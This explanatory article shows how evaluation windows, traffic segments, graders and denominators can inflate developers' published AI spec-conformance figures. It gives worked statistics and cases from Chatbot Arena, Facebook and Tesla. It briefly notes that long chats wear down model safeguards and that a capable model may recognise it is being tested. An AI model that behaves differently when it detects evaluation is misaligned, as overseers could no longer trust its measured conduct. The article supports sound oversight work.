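# How the choice of time window and traffic sample can inflate AI conformance figures

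## What a conformance figure is made of

A conformance figure is the share of an AI system's graded outputs that meet a stated rule, over a stated period and body of use. For example, a developer might report that its assistant followed its guidelines in 97% of last month's conversations. AI developers have begun to publish such figures, and outsiders want more of them because the developers now publish the rules too.

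Such a rulebook is usually called a model spec (short for model specification), a public document in which a developer sets out how it intends its model to behave. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is Claude's Constitution. The contents range from absolute prohibitions to matters of style. For example, OpenAI's document prohibits sexual content involving minors and also calls for refusals that are short and never preachy. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the practice has spread to developers around the world, although little independent guidance exists on how to write a spec.

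A spec states how models are intended to behave, but models fall short of it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect the document. Part of the gap is deliberate, since OpenAI tries to keep the text up to three months ahead of actual behaviour. But training can also teach a model something that contradicts the spec, and no training process covers every situation users create. A model may even give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, then act differently in new situations. These gaps cannot be found by reading the spec, so someone has to examine outputs and count how many conform. This is presumably why OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) opens by saying that the company cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it.

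Outside researchers have also measured conformance. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) wrote test prompts for every statement in three developers' documents and had each developer's own model judge the answers. They consider it a minimum standard that a model should satisfy its developer's rules as judged by that developer's own model. Anthropic's models passed about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

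### The case for results after release

In February 2026 Alan Chan, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, proposed that developers report regularly on how far their models follow their specs. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that a published spec can help parents decide whether a child should use a model and gives the public something to criticise. Both uses depend on evidence that the model follows the spec. Without that evidence, people may trust a model that ignores its spec, and a developer could answer criticism by rewriting the spec without changing the model.

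Chan wants developers to test every behaviour in the spec and publish the results in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. He also wants them to list serious violations in one place and describe their internal processes for keeping a model to its spec. Most importantly here, he asks for results from after release at regular intervals, in standalone reports, system card updates or a live dashboard. Tests before release have known gaps. Developers run them against tight deadlines, the tests tend to miss extremely long chats that wear down a model's safeguards, and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Production traffic, meaning real use of the deployed system, can show what these tests miss.

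There is no settled method for measuring conformance in real use. NIST, the US standards agency, held three workshops with practitioners in 2025, and its *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* describes a growing demand for monitoring in real use but a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for the methods. It lists how often to monitor as an open question. A developer that wants to publish a regular figure therefore has to choose its own period, traffic and method.

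OpenAI has piloted estimates of how often certain behaviours occur in traffic that resembles production use. In September 2026 it also began to disclose incidents of misalignment under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, starting with six reports. Incident reports are valuable, but they do not give a rate, because six bad conversations would produce the same six reports whether they occurred among a thousand conversations or a billion.

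Chan writes that it may be unclear how to interpret a conformance rate such as 95%, and that the difference between 95% and 98% could also be meaningless. A low score might reflect a behaviour that is hard to instil rather than a lack of effort. Two developers' figures may not be comparable even where the behaviour has the same name. For example, *SpecEval* tested OpenAI's models against 46 statements, Anthropic's against 49, and Google's against 23 rules for a research chatbot called Sparrow. Chan notes that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models. He also worries that pressure to score well could push developers towards vaguer specs, which are easier to satisfy.

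### Six choices behind one number

Suppose an assistant truly conforms to its spec in 97% of conversations every week, and its developer grades 1,000 conversations each week. The developer has to make six choices before it can produce a weekly figure.

| Choice | What it settles | One possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Which document, in which version, and how to read it | The spec in force on the day of the conversation |
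| Evaluation window | The first and last day whose outputs count | Monday to Sunday |
| Traffic segment | Which products, users, languages, tasks or conversation lengths count | All production traffic |
| Sampling rule | How conversations get from the traffic to the grader | A random 1,000 |
| Grader | Who judges, and where the line between pass and fail lies | One model with fixed instructions |
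| Denominator | What counts as one case, and which cases stay in the total | Every graded conversation, refusals included |

Even the rule can be read more or less strictly, which can change the figure. One statement in OpenAI's spec asks the assistant to help prevent imminent harm, but to do so with a disclaimer and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that most models scored badly on it. In one case, the judges followed the letter of the statement and failed models for giving CPR instructions, which are exactly what a bystander would need. Under a looser reading, the same answers would have passed.

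A conformance figure also depends on how finely evaluators divide the document. *SpecEval* divided OpenAI's spec into 46 statements, a project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, divided it into 197 testable tenets, and OpenAI's own evaluation team divided it into 225 focus areas, though they did not all use the same version. In a plain average over such items, splitting one easy section into ten gives it ten times the weight. Changes to the spec also affect the figures. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values and retired some sections, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, so monthly figures that span that date may measure conformance to two different rules under one name.

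The window, the segment and the sampling rule determine which conversations are examined. A window can be a calendar week or a rolling period, with each day's figure covering the most recent 30 days. A segment might be the paid product or conversations in English. The sampling rule then picks cases from the conversations that fall within both, and its purpose affects the result. Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to elicit a mix of compliant and non-compliant answers, which is sensible in an audit that looks for weak spots. The 76% figure therefore does not estimate how often OpenAI's models conform in ordinary use. OpenAI's published rates have a similar limit, as Guo and Wolfe (2026) caution in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that the rates are not weighted by real-world use.

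Graders can disagree widely about the same answers. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models on rules from published specs and had three different AI models judge the same stored answers. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the three judges found violation rates of 35.0%, 22.5% and 42.5% on the strictest rules in OpenAI's spec. They ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, so a comparison between models under one grader is more reliable than a single percentage. The test questions were purpose-built and some were adversarial, so disagreement on everyday traffic could well be smaller, but even a small disagreement can matter. If a grader misses one violation in three and makes no other mistakes, the assistant's true conformance rate of 97% is reported as 98%.

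Even a single grader needs a cutoff between pass and fail. The grader that Guo and Wolfe describe marks each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or a 7 counts as compliant. Counting a 5 as compliant too could raise the conformance figure but not lower it.

The denominator also depends on two decisions, the first of which is what to exclude. Rhodes and Singer leave out questions that a model declines to answer, and they point out that selective refusal therefore raises a model's score without the model having met any obligation. When they counted every such case as a violation, GPT-4o lost 1.3 points on OpenAI's spec and two Claude models lost 2.1 and 2.9. Those shifts are modest in their data, where scores differ by more than ten points, but they would be large relative to a violation rate of 3%.

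The other decision is what counts as one case. GPT-4o violated the strictest rules in 36.2% of test questions, but it violated 70.7% of those rules at least once, because each rule came with several questions. Counting conversations instead of messages has a similar effect. Suppose each of the assistant's 1,000 conversations contains ten replies, and each of the 30 bad conversations contains one bad reply. Then 97% of conversations conform, but 99.7% of replies do. In some of its tests of long conversations, OpenAI reports the share of messages that do not violate policy, which is the higher kind of figure.

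### Sampling error and selection bias

Once the developer has made all six choices, the calculation is short. If *n* is the number of graded cases and *k* the number that conform, the estimated conformance rate is

p = k / n

The estimate will wobble from week to week even if the assistant never changes, because each week brings a different thousand conversations. The size of the wobble follows from the fact that each case is either a pass or a fail. A single pass-or-fail case has variance p(1 − p), averaging *n* independent cases divides the variance by *n*, and the square root gives the standard error:

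SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% confidence interval. For the assistant, the standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000), or about 0.54 percentage points. The developer can expect about 30 violations in a typical week. In roughly 19 weeks out of 20, the figure will fall between 95.9% and 98.1%, or about 40 to 20 violations.

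The formula assumes that cases are independent, but conversations in real traffic often are not. One user may return many times, or one software fault may affect a whole afternoon of conversations. If the 1,000 conversations came from 250 users with four each, and each user's four always passed or failed together, they would carry the information of only 250 independent conversations, and the standard error would double to 1.08 points. Miller measured this effect on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, and found that the standard error adjusted for the grouping was three times the simple one.

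Small samples can also make a conformance figure look more certain than it is. Fifty conversations without a violation give p = 1 and a standard error of zero, as if the assistant were certain to conform every time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this calculation below a few hundred cases. A thousand conversations a week is enough for the headline figure, though perhaps not for a breakdown by language or product.

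Near the top of the scale, a one-point change in a conformance rate is large. An assistant that goes from 97% to 98% has gone from 30 violations per thousand conversations to 20, so reported violations have fallen by a third. At a million conversations a day, that would mean 10,000 fewer violations daily. The change is easier to see in the violation rate, which falls from 3% to 2%.

Yet a single pair of weeks cannot establish such an improvement. The difference between a week at 97% and a week at 98% has a standard error of about 0.70 points, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The 95% interval for the improvement therefore runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 2.4. The developer would need to grade about 1,900 conversations in each week for the interval around a one-point gain to exclude zero.

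This is sampling error, which a larger grading budget can reduce. Grading 10,000 conversations a week lowers the standard error of the assistant's figure to 0.17 points, and grading 100,000 lowers it to 0.05.

Selection bias is the error that arises when the counted cases differ systematically from the rest, and grading more cases chosen the same way does not remove it. Suppose that 90% of the assistant's conversations are short and conform 98% of the time, while the other 10% are long and conform 88% of the time. The overall rate is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 88% = 97%. If the sampling rule picks only short conversations, the measured rate will be about 98%, one point too high. With 1,000 graded conversations, the confidence interval runs from 97.1% to 98.9%, which is wide enough to make a careful reader hesitate. With 100,000, it narrows to between 97.9% and 98.1%, so the wrong figure looks more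 certain even though the true rate is far outside the interval.

The bias in this example is as large as an improvement that a developer would consider worth announcing. The standard error does not reflect it, because the formula contains only *p* and *n*. The standard error also does not reflect violations that a grader misses, which are a separate problem that more data does not fix either.

All of this can happen without any intent to mislead. A team might drop long conversations because they cost more to grade, or because a privacy rule bars access to them. Chan writes that developers could misrepresent their results for the sake of reputation or make honest mistakes. Someone who sees only the 98% cannot tell which has happened, but either way, the correction is to find out how often the assistant conforms in the conversations that nobody graded.

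## Choosing the time window

Whoever sets the start date, length and end date of an evaluation window can usually also decide whether to publish the result. Each of these four choices can change a conformance figure even when the assistant's behavior stays the same. A developer may have good reasons for any of them, so it helps to know how much each can raise the figure.

### The best of several weeks

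An assistant might conform in 97% of conversations every week, while its developer grades a random sample of 1,000 conversations each week. If the developer publishes only the best result from the past 12 weeks, the published figure will be too high on average, even if every grade is correct.

Let *k* now stand for the number of weeks to choose from. Sampling error makes each week's figure miss the true rate *p* by some number of standard errors, so the figure for week *i* is

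pᵢ = p + SE × Zᵢ

Each Zᵢ is approximately a draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All the weeks have the same *p* and the same standard error, so the best figure comes from the week with the largest draw. Its expected value is

expected best figure = p + SE × mₖ

where mₖ is the expected maximum of *k* independent standard normal draws. To find it, write Φ(z) for the chance that a single draw falls below z. The largest of *k* draws falls below z only if all of them do, which has probability Φ(z)ᵏ. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, and averaging z over that density gives

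mₖ = ∫ z · k · φ(z) · Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the bell curve itself and the integral runs over all values of z. For two weeks, the answer is exactly 1/√π, or about 0.56. For 12 weeks, a computer gives 1.63. The standard error in the example is 0.54 points, so the best of 12 weeks comes out 0.88 points too high on average, at about 97.9%. It looks as if violations had fallen from 30 per thousand conversations to 21.

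| Weeks to choose from | mₖ | Expected best figure, 1,000 graded a week | Expected best figure, 10,000 graded a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 97.3% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| 12 | 1.63 | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 52 | 2.26 | 98.2% | 97.4% |

The gain grows more slowly with each week added to the choice, so choosing among four weeks gives more than 60% of the gain from choosing among 12. These are averages, and some developers will be luckier. In about a third of 12-week periods, at least one week will reach 98% by chance alone.

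An ordinary confidence interval gives little protection against this inflation. Around a best week of 97.9%, it would run from 97.0% to 98.8%, with the true rate right at the lower edge. The interval is valid only if nobody chose the week for its result. If someone did, it needs a correction for the number of weeks they could choose from.

The developer could also let the week begin on any day, which gives 78 seven-day windows in the same 12 weeks. The expected gain is then at least 0.88 points, because the original 12 weeks are among the 78. It is less than the gain of about 1.3 points that 78 independent windows would give, because the windows overlap. A window that starts on Tuesday shares six of its seven days with the one that starts on Monday. If the Monday window has a low figure, the Tuesday window probably does too, so it adds little to the chance of a high one.

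So far we have assumed that the assistant's behaviour is constant, which is probably untrue of most real systems. Updates, new features and changes in who uses the product can all shift the true rate. Suppose it varies from week to week around 97%, with a standard deviation of one point. Combined with the sampling error of 0.54 points, this gives a total standard deviation of √(0.54² + 1²), or 1.14 points, and the measured rate in the best of 12 weeks would then be about 98.9%.

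More grading would reduce the gain from luck, as the table's last column shows, but would barely reduce the gain from real swings. Even with 100,000 graded conversations a week, the best of 12 weeks would still average about 98.6%. The assistant really would have behaved better in that week, but the week's figure would still be a poor guide to the other 11.

### Short windows and long ones

A rolling figure removes some of this freedom, because the window moves forward on a fixed schedule. The developer still has to choose its length. Suppose the assistant has one week at 90%, perhaps because of a faulty update, with every other week at 97%. If each week contributes the same number of conversations, and leaving sampling error aside, the four-week figure falls to

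(97 + 97 + 97 + 90) / 4 = 95.25%

It stays there for four weekly updates. At the fifth, the bad week drops out and the figure returns to 97%, although the assistant behaved no better that week than the week before. The weekly change in a four-week figure depends equally on the week that enters and the week that leaves:

change = (entering week − leaving week) / 4

A rise of 1.75 points could therefore come from an excellent new week or from an old bad week dropping out of the window. Readers cannot tell which from the rolling figure alone, so there is good reason to publish the weekly figures beside it.

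With a 12-week window, the same bad week lowers the figure only to 96.42%, but the effect lasts for 12 weeks.

| Weeks after the bad week | That week alone | Four-week figure | Twelve-week figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 95.25% | 96.42% |
| 1 to 3 | 97% | 95.25% | 96.42% |
| 4 to 11 | 97% | 97% | 96.42% |
| 12 or more | 97% | 97% | 97% |

If the developer publishes every week, the failure affects the published figures with either window length. It lowers the four-week figure by 1.75 points for four weeks and the 12-week figure by 0.58 points for 12 weeks, so the weekly reductions add up to seven points either way.

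If a developer publishes a figure for "the last 28 days" only once every 12 weeks, eight of those 12 weeks never enter any published figure. A bad week at a random time then has a two-in-three chance of going unreported. To cover every week, the window has to be at least as long as the time between publications.

Longer windows also have less sampling error, and there are fewer separate windows to pick from. The standard error falls from 0.54 points for one week to 0.27 for four weeks and 0.16 for 12. But longer windows take more time to reflect a change in the assistant's true rate. If that rate fell permanently from 97% to 95%, the four-week figure would reach 95% after four weeks, while the 12-week figure would still be at 96.33%.

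A developer could also avoid a cutoff by giving recent data more weight in the conformance figure. Arena, a website that ranks AI models from the public's use of them, does this in its ranking of AI agents so that the ranking reflects their current strengths. If each week counted three quarters as much as the week after it, the bad week would first pull the figure down to 95.25%, as in the four-week window. The figure would then recover gradually, to 95.7% a week later and 96.0% the week after that. It would not jump when the bad week reached a certain age, but it would be harder to explain.

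A company may also change the length of its window for reasons unrelated to its results. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta announced that from 2026 it would release its transparency reports twice a year instead of every quarter, to match the timing of reports required by the European Union's Digital Services Act. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) included a report on content enforcement for the whole second half of 2025. In the running example, one week at 90% lowers a quarterly average by 0.54 points and a half-yearly average by 0.27. A company that lengthens its window can keep the detail by continuing to publish figures for the shorter periods.

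### Starting after a fix and stopping at a high point

The start date matters most when something has gone wrong. Suppose a faulty update lowers an assistant's conformance to 90% for four weeks, the developer repairs it, and conformance is 97% for the next eight weeks. The figure for all 12 weeks is 94.67%. Starting the count on the day after the repair raises it to 97% but leaves out 400 of the 640 violations the developer found.

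There is a fair case for the later start, because the faulty version is no longer deployed and someone deciding whether to use the assistant today wants to know how the current version behaves. The 94.67% figure describes neither version. A developer might also restart the count when its model spec changes.

But the 97% figure doesn't reflect what people experienced if they used the assistant during the four bad weeks. Restarting the count also removes evidence of how often the developer releases faulty updates. If every 12-week period began with a similar fault and every count began after the repair, the published figure would always be 97%, even though the assistant's average was 94.67%. So the later start is reasonable for a claim about the current version but misleading for a claim about the developer's record. The developer can support both claims by publishing both figures, with the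 date of the repair and the reason for the restart.

Restarting after a bad week can also make a useless fix look effective. If the true rate is 97% throughout, the worst of 12 weeks will average about 96.1%, by the reverse of the calculation for the best week. If the developer responds with a change that has no effect, the following week will still average 97%, so chance alone will produce an apparent improvement of almost a point.

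In July 2026, Arena restarted the vote count on four of its leaderboards for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that had joined the site in June. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the model's scores there would now reflect only votes from July 1 onwards. Arena gave no reason in the entry. The scores measure which answers people prefer rather than conformance, and Arena rather than Anthropic announced the change. Still, readers can learn from the public entry that the earlier votes no longer count, which they could not tell from a new score alone.

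The choice of end date can inflate the figure in a similar way. A developer that closes its count just before a bad week will report 97%, and the bad week will fall into the next report or into none. The developer could also watch the running total and stop when it looks good. In the simplest version, it grades one week, then a second, and then decides whether to publish the first week alone or the average of both. This adds 0.15 points on average in the running example, and more chances to stop would add more. The 0.15 points is half the gain from a free choice between two separate weeks, because the two-week average already contains the first week.

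Arena has a rule against this for models that are already public. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, states that nobody can pause or end testing of a public model once it has begun, and that Arena will publish the score when testing is complete. For unreleased models, however, the developer may withdraw the model during the test, and Arena shares the results only with the developer. That arrangement has long been controversial.

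### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Measuring many things and publishing only the best result inflates a developer's figures in the same way as picking its best week. The best-documented example in AI involves preference scores for model variants rather than conformance figures for time periods, but the same calculation applies.

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) shows visitors two anonymous answers to a prompt and asks which is better. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also sampled live contests from January to March 2025 to look for unreleased models under private names. They found 27 private variants from Meta before the release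 of its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Providers did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

It is less clear how much a provider could gain this way. Singh and colleagues simulated the process, but two results in their text are inconsistent: a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and about 50 from testing 20. Under the formula for mₖ, the first result implies that the scores have a standard deviation of 65 points, and the second implies 27.

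LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary and unrelated to its real scores. Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points.

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues also tested the live site by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

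LMArena correctly objected that the margins of error of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, and if they were 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points. Two identical copies would then differ by 12 points on average. But a provider can benefit from this noise by publishing only its best score. It would gain about 6 points on average with two identical copies and about 22 points with 27 copies.

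LMArena's stronger argument is that the gain fades as new votes come in, because those votes are independent of the choice. The same would happen with a conformance figure. If the developer who picked the best of 12 weeks combined that week with one new week, the expected figure would drop from 97.9% to 97.4%, and with more new weeks it would approach 97%.

LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between variants. According to the note, the real differences are not a problem, because helping a provider find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. This seems right for model variants, since the provider can release the best one to users. It does not apply to time windows, because a developer that reports its best week cannot repeat that week for users.

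Even with variants, the argument holds only if the released model is the one that was scored. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that an experimental version of Llama 4 reached second place on the leaderboard. Meta had openly labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the public release, which wrote in a noticeably different style.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena denied favouring large companies and said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024. It also said that any provider could submit several variants, and that in 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

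Singh and colleagues asked for a ban on withholding scores and a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Arena has adopted neither. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it still allows several private variants and shares their results only with the provider. Since September 2025, however, it has marked scores based on votes from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. A provider that wants a score on the leaderboard before the public release must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

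The preliminary label deals with the part of the gain that comes from luck. But to estimate that part before the new votes arrive, a reader also needs to know how many variants the provider tested. Similarly, a developer's best week means little unless the reader knows how many weeks it was chosen from.

### Facebook's missing quarter

In August 2021, Facebook published its first report on its most widely viewed content in the United States. The report covered April to June, and the popular links it listed included local news stories, a cat GIF and a website for former Green Bay Packers players. Two days later, The New York Times' *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts* (2021) reported that the company had prepared a similar report for January to March and decided not to release it.

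In the earlier quarter, the most viewed link, seen by nearly 54 million accounts, was a news article about a Florida doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The 19th most popular page, with 81.4 million viewers, belonged to The Epoch Times, a newspaper that had promoted conspiracy theories. According to internal emails obtained by The New York Times, executives debated whether the report would cause a public relations problem, and the company then shelved it.

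Facebook spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had expected the report to attract attention and had wanted to make fixes to the system first. He conceded some of the criticism: "We're guilty of cleaning up our house a bit before we invited company." Facebook released the first-quarter report the day after the story appeared.

The contents were less damning than the decision to withhold them might suggest. Michigan Public's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* (2021) points out that the article about the doctor was factual and noted that nobody had found a link to the vaccine. Most of the top 20 links in both quarters were to nonpolitical content, and the published report also included a link to The Epoch Times that had 44.2 million viewers. Such lists also cover only a small part of what people see. In the first quarter of 2026, the top 20 web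 domains together accounted for about 0.3% of views in the US feed, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*.

Even so, the choice of quarter changed what the public could learn about Facebook during a vaccination campaign. The two lists differed because the most popular content had changed, not because of sampling error. The withheld report would have been the first in the series, so without it the series appeared to start later. By contrast, readers would notice a gap if a company skipped a quarter after publishing every quarter for three years.

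Stone shared the first-quarter report through a link that soon expired. Hendrix (2021) put a copy online in *Document* two days after the report's release.

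## Choosing which traffic to count

After choosing a time window, a developer has to decide which conversations from it to count. Conformance can differ widely between kinds of use, so leaving out a small segment can raise the conformance figure as much as leaving out a much larger one.

Suppose an assistant's traffic falls into three segments. Short chats make up 90% of conversations and conform 99.5% of the time. Long conversations make up 8% and conform 95% of the time. The other 2% are agent tasks, in which the assistant works through a job in many steps with tools such as a web browser, and these conform only 80% of the time. The overall figure is a weighted mean, in which each segment's rate *p* counts in proportion to its share of traffic *w*:

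P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

0.90 × 99.5% + 0.08 × 95% + 0.02 × 80% = 98.75%

A developer that counts only short chats can report 99.5% conformance. The reported violation rate then falls from 125 to 50 per 10,000 conversations, a 60% reduction, although the assistant's behavior has not changed.

Agent tasks are 2% of the conversations but produce 40 of the 125 violations. Leaving out a segment raises the conformance figure by the segment's share of conversations times the gap between its conformance rate and that of the remaining conversations. For agent tasks, that is 0.02 × (99.13 − 80), or 0.38 percentage points. Leaving out long conversations, a segment four times as large, raises the figure by only 0.33 points.

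A developer can have good reasons to report a narrow figure. Its grader may only be able to read text, or a contract may bar it from looking at business customers' data. The 99.5% figure is also more useful than the 98.75% figure to someone who uses the assistant only for short chats. But the rate for short chats is misleading if the developer presents it as the rate for the whole product.

Even a developer that includes all three segments has to choose how to weight them. The 98.75% figure counts every conversation equally, though an agent task may run for hours. If a long conversation contains five times as much text as a short chat, and an agent task 20 times as much, weighting by text lowers the figure to 93.9%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes a typical conversation, while the second describes a typical page of the assistant's output.

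### When the mix of traffic changes

The shares of traffic can also change without any decision by the developer. For simpler arithmetic, suppose there are now only two segments and the developer replaces the assistant with a new version.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 90% of traffic, 99.5% conform | 95% of traffic, 99.4% conform |
| Agent tasks | 10% of traffic, 80% conform | 5% of traffic, 79% conform |
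| Overall figure | 97.55% | 98.38% |

The new version conforms less often than the old one in both chats and agent tasks, yet its overall figure is 0.83 points higher. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The old version's violation rate was 40 times as high in agent tasks as in chats, so halving agent tasks' share of the traffic removes far more violations than the slightly worse behaviour adds.

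Many ordinary events could change the mix in this way. The developer might raise the price of agent tasks or attract many new users who only want to chat. Customers might also give up on agent tasks because the new version does them badly, in which case the overall figure would improve because the product had become worse at those tasks.

The usual remedy is standardisation, which means applying one fixed mix to both versions. Demographers compare death rates between countries in this way, so that a country does not look unhealthy merely because its people are old. With the old mix, the new version scores

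0.90 × 99.4% + 0.10 × 79% = 97.36%

This is 0.19 points below the old version's 97.55%. With the new mix, the old version would have scored 98.53%, which is 0.15 points above the new version. The published rise of 0.83 points therefore combines a 0.98-point gain from the change in traffic with a 0.15-point loss from the change in behaviour.

The new version has a lower overall rate under both mixes because it is worse in both segments. If it were better in one and worse in the other, the choice of mix could determine which version scored higher. For example, a new version that conforms in 99.7% of chats and 79% of agent tasks would score higher than the old version if agent tasks were less than a sixth of traffic, and lower if they were more. No mix is neutral in such a case, but a developer that publishes the rate for each segment lets readers apply the mix that matters to them.

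Small segments need extra grading to produce a reliable rate. If agent tasks are 2% of traffic, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will contain only about 20 of them, and a rate of 80% measured on 20 cases has a standard error of nearly nine percentage points.

### Road types in Tesla's crash statistics

Carmakers' published crash rates for driver-assistance systems have the same problem, because drivers choose which roads to use the systems on. Tesla's statistics are the best-known example. Like an overall conformance figure, the number of crashes per mile across all roads is a weighted mean, with each type of road weighted by its share of the miles.

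Tesla began publishing quarterly figures in 2018 for Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. From mid-2018 to early 2021, Teslas on Autopilot averaged 43% fewer crashes per mile than manually driven Teslas with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated how much of that gap came from differences in the roads they were driven on. In a study of a small group of Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, which Goodall treated as freeways, compared with 30% of manual miles. In a larger study of about 3,500 American drivers, there were twice as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them.

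In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures came to 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot and 48.8 without it. If *f* is Autopilot's crash rate on freeways, and the rate elsewhere is 2.01 times as high, then

0.93 × f + 0.07 × 2.01 × f = 23.9

This gives 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. In the larger study, only 28% of miles were on freeways. With that mix, Autopilot's rate would be 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or 38.6. The same calculation gives 49.5 for manual driving, so the gap for that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%. Over all 11 quarters, Autopilot's average advantage fell from 43% to 10%, and in two of them the adjusted crash rate was higher with Autopilot than without.

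The 10% is a rough estimate. It assumes that the difference between road types is the same for Tesla drivers as for everyone else, and that a couple of dozen cars, many of them driven around Boston, represent Tesla's customers. Goodall had to use outside data because Tesla's reports contained neither total miles nor road types. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla’s Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, records that Tesla later revised its past reports, in January 2022, to fit two new categories, with and without Autopilot.

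Tesla now publishes much more. In November 2025 it separated highway from non-highway driving in its safety report on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. This more capable system also drives on city streets but still needs a watchful driver. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* calls the separation a good start but objects that Tesla had not made clear what it counts as a highway. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence it assembled to win European approval for FSD, divides roads into four classes. The figures below cover January to October 2025 in North America and compare FSD with people driving Teslas that have active safety features.

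| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Manual, major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The collision rate with FSD is 61% lower than with manual driving across all roads. But a larger share of FSD miles are on highways, where collisions are rarest. Adjusting FSD's rates to the mix of roads in manual driving gives 0.26 collisions per million miles, 48% lower than the manual rate. Road type therefore explains about a fifth of the advantage, far less than Goodall found for Autopilot. FSD has the lower rate on every type of road.

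Drivers also choose when to use the system, which can bias the comparison even within a single class of road. Koopman calls this the problem of easy miles. For example, some drivers report that FSD turns off in sun glare, leaving a human to drive the dangerous stretch. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot currently separate its fleet data by traffic density, weather, time of day or difficulty of the situation, and it advises readers to treat the results as associations, not as proof that FSD causes fewer collisions.

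A hypothetical case shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that difficult conditions make a crash four times as likely, and that they account for 30% of manual miles but only 5% of FSD miles. If FSD and human drivers were equally safe in the same conditions, FSD's crash rate would still be

(0.95 + 0.05 × 4) / (0.70 + 0.30 × 4) = 0.61

times the manual rate, or 39% lower. Selection of that strength would account for most of the remaining 48%. Nobody has shown that it is that strong, but Tesla's published data cannot rule it out. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison could find FSD more dangerous than driving without it, or could not.

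Tesla says that comparing cars within its own fleet is the most direct and statistically valid method, and that the safety benefit is "clear and undeniable". The first claim is reasonable, since the cars are similar and their sensors record crashes in the same way. The company's comparison with the average American car is weaker. Federal data do not classify crashes by road type as Tesla does, so Tesla applied the ratio of highway to non-highway crashes in its own manually driven cars to the national rate. It argues that a fleet of over three million US vehicles is representative enough for this. Researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo instead built separate benchmarks for freeways and surface streets from police-reported crashes and public mileage data in four states (Scanlon, McMurry et al., 2025).

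The comparison with the American average also used two different definitions of a crash. According to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*, Reuters found that Tesla had counted its own crashes when airbags deployed, but other cars' crashes when a vehicle had to be towed. Counting airbag crashes for both reduced a claim of "10 times safer" to about three times. In June 2026 two US senators asked the federal road safety agency to make companies disclose miles driven, road type and operating conditions (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Outsiders could use that data to do the standardisation themselves.

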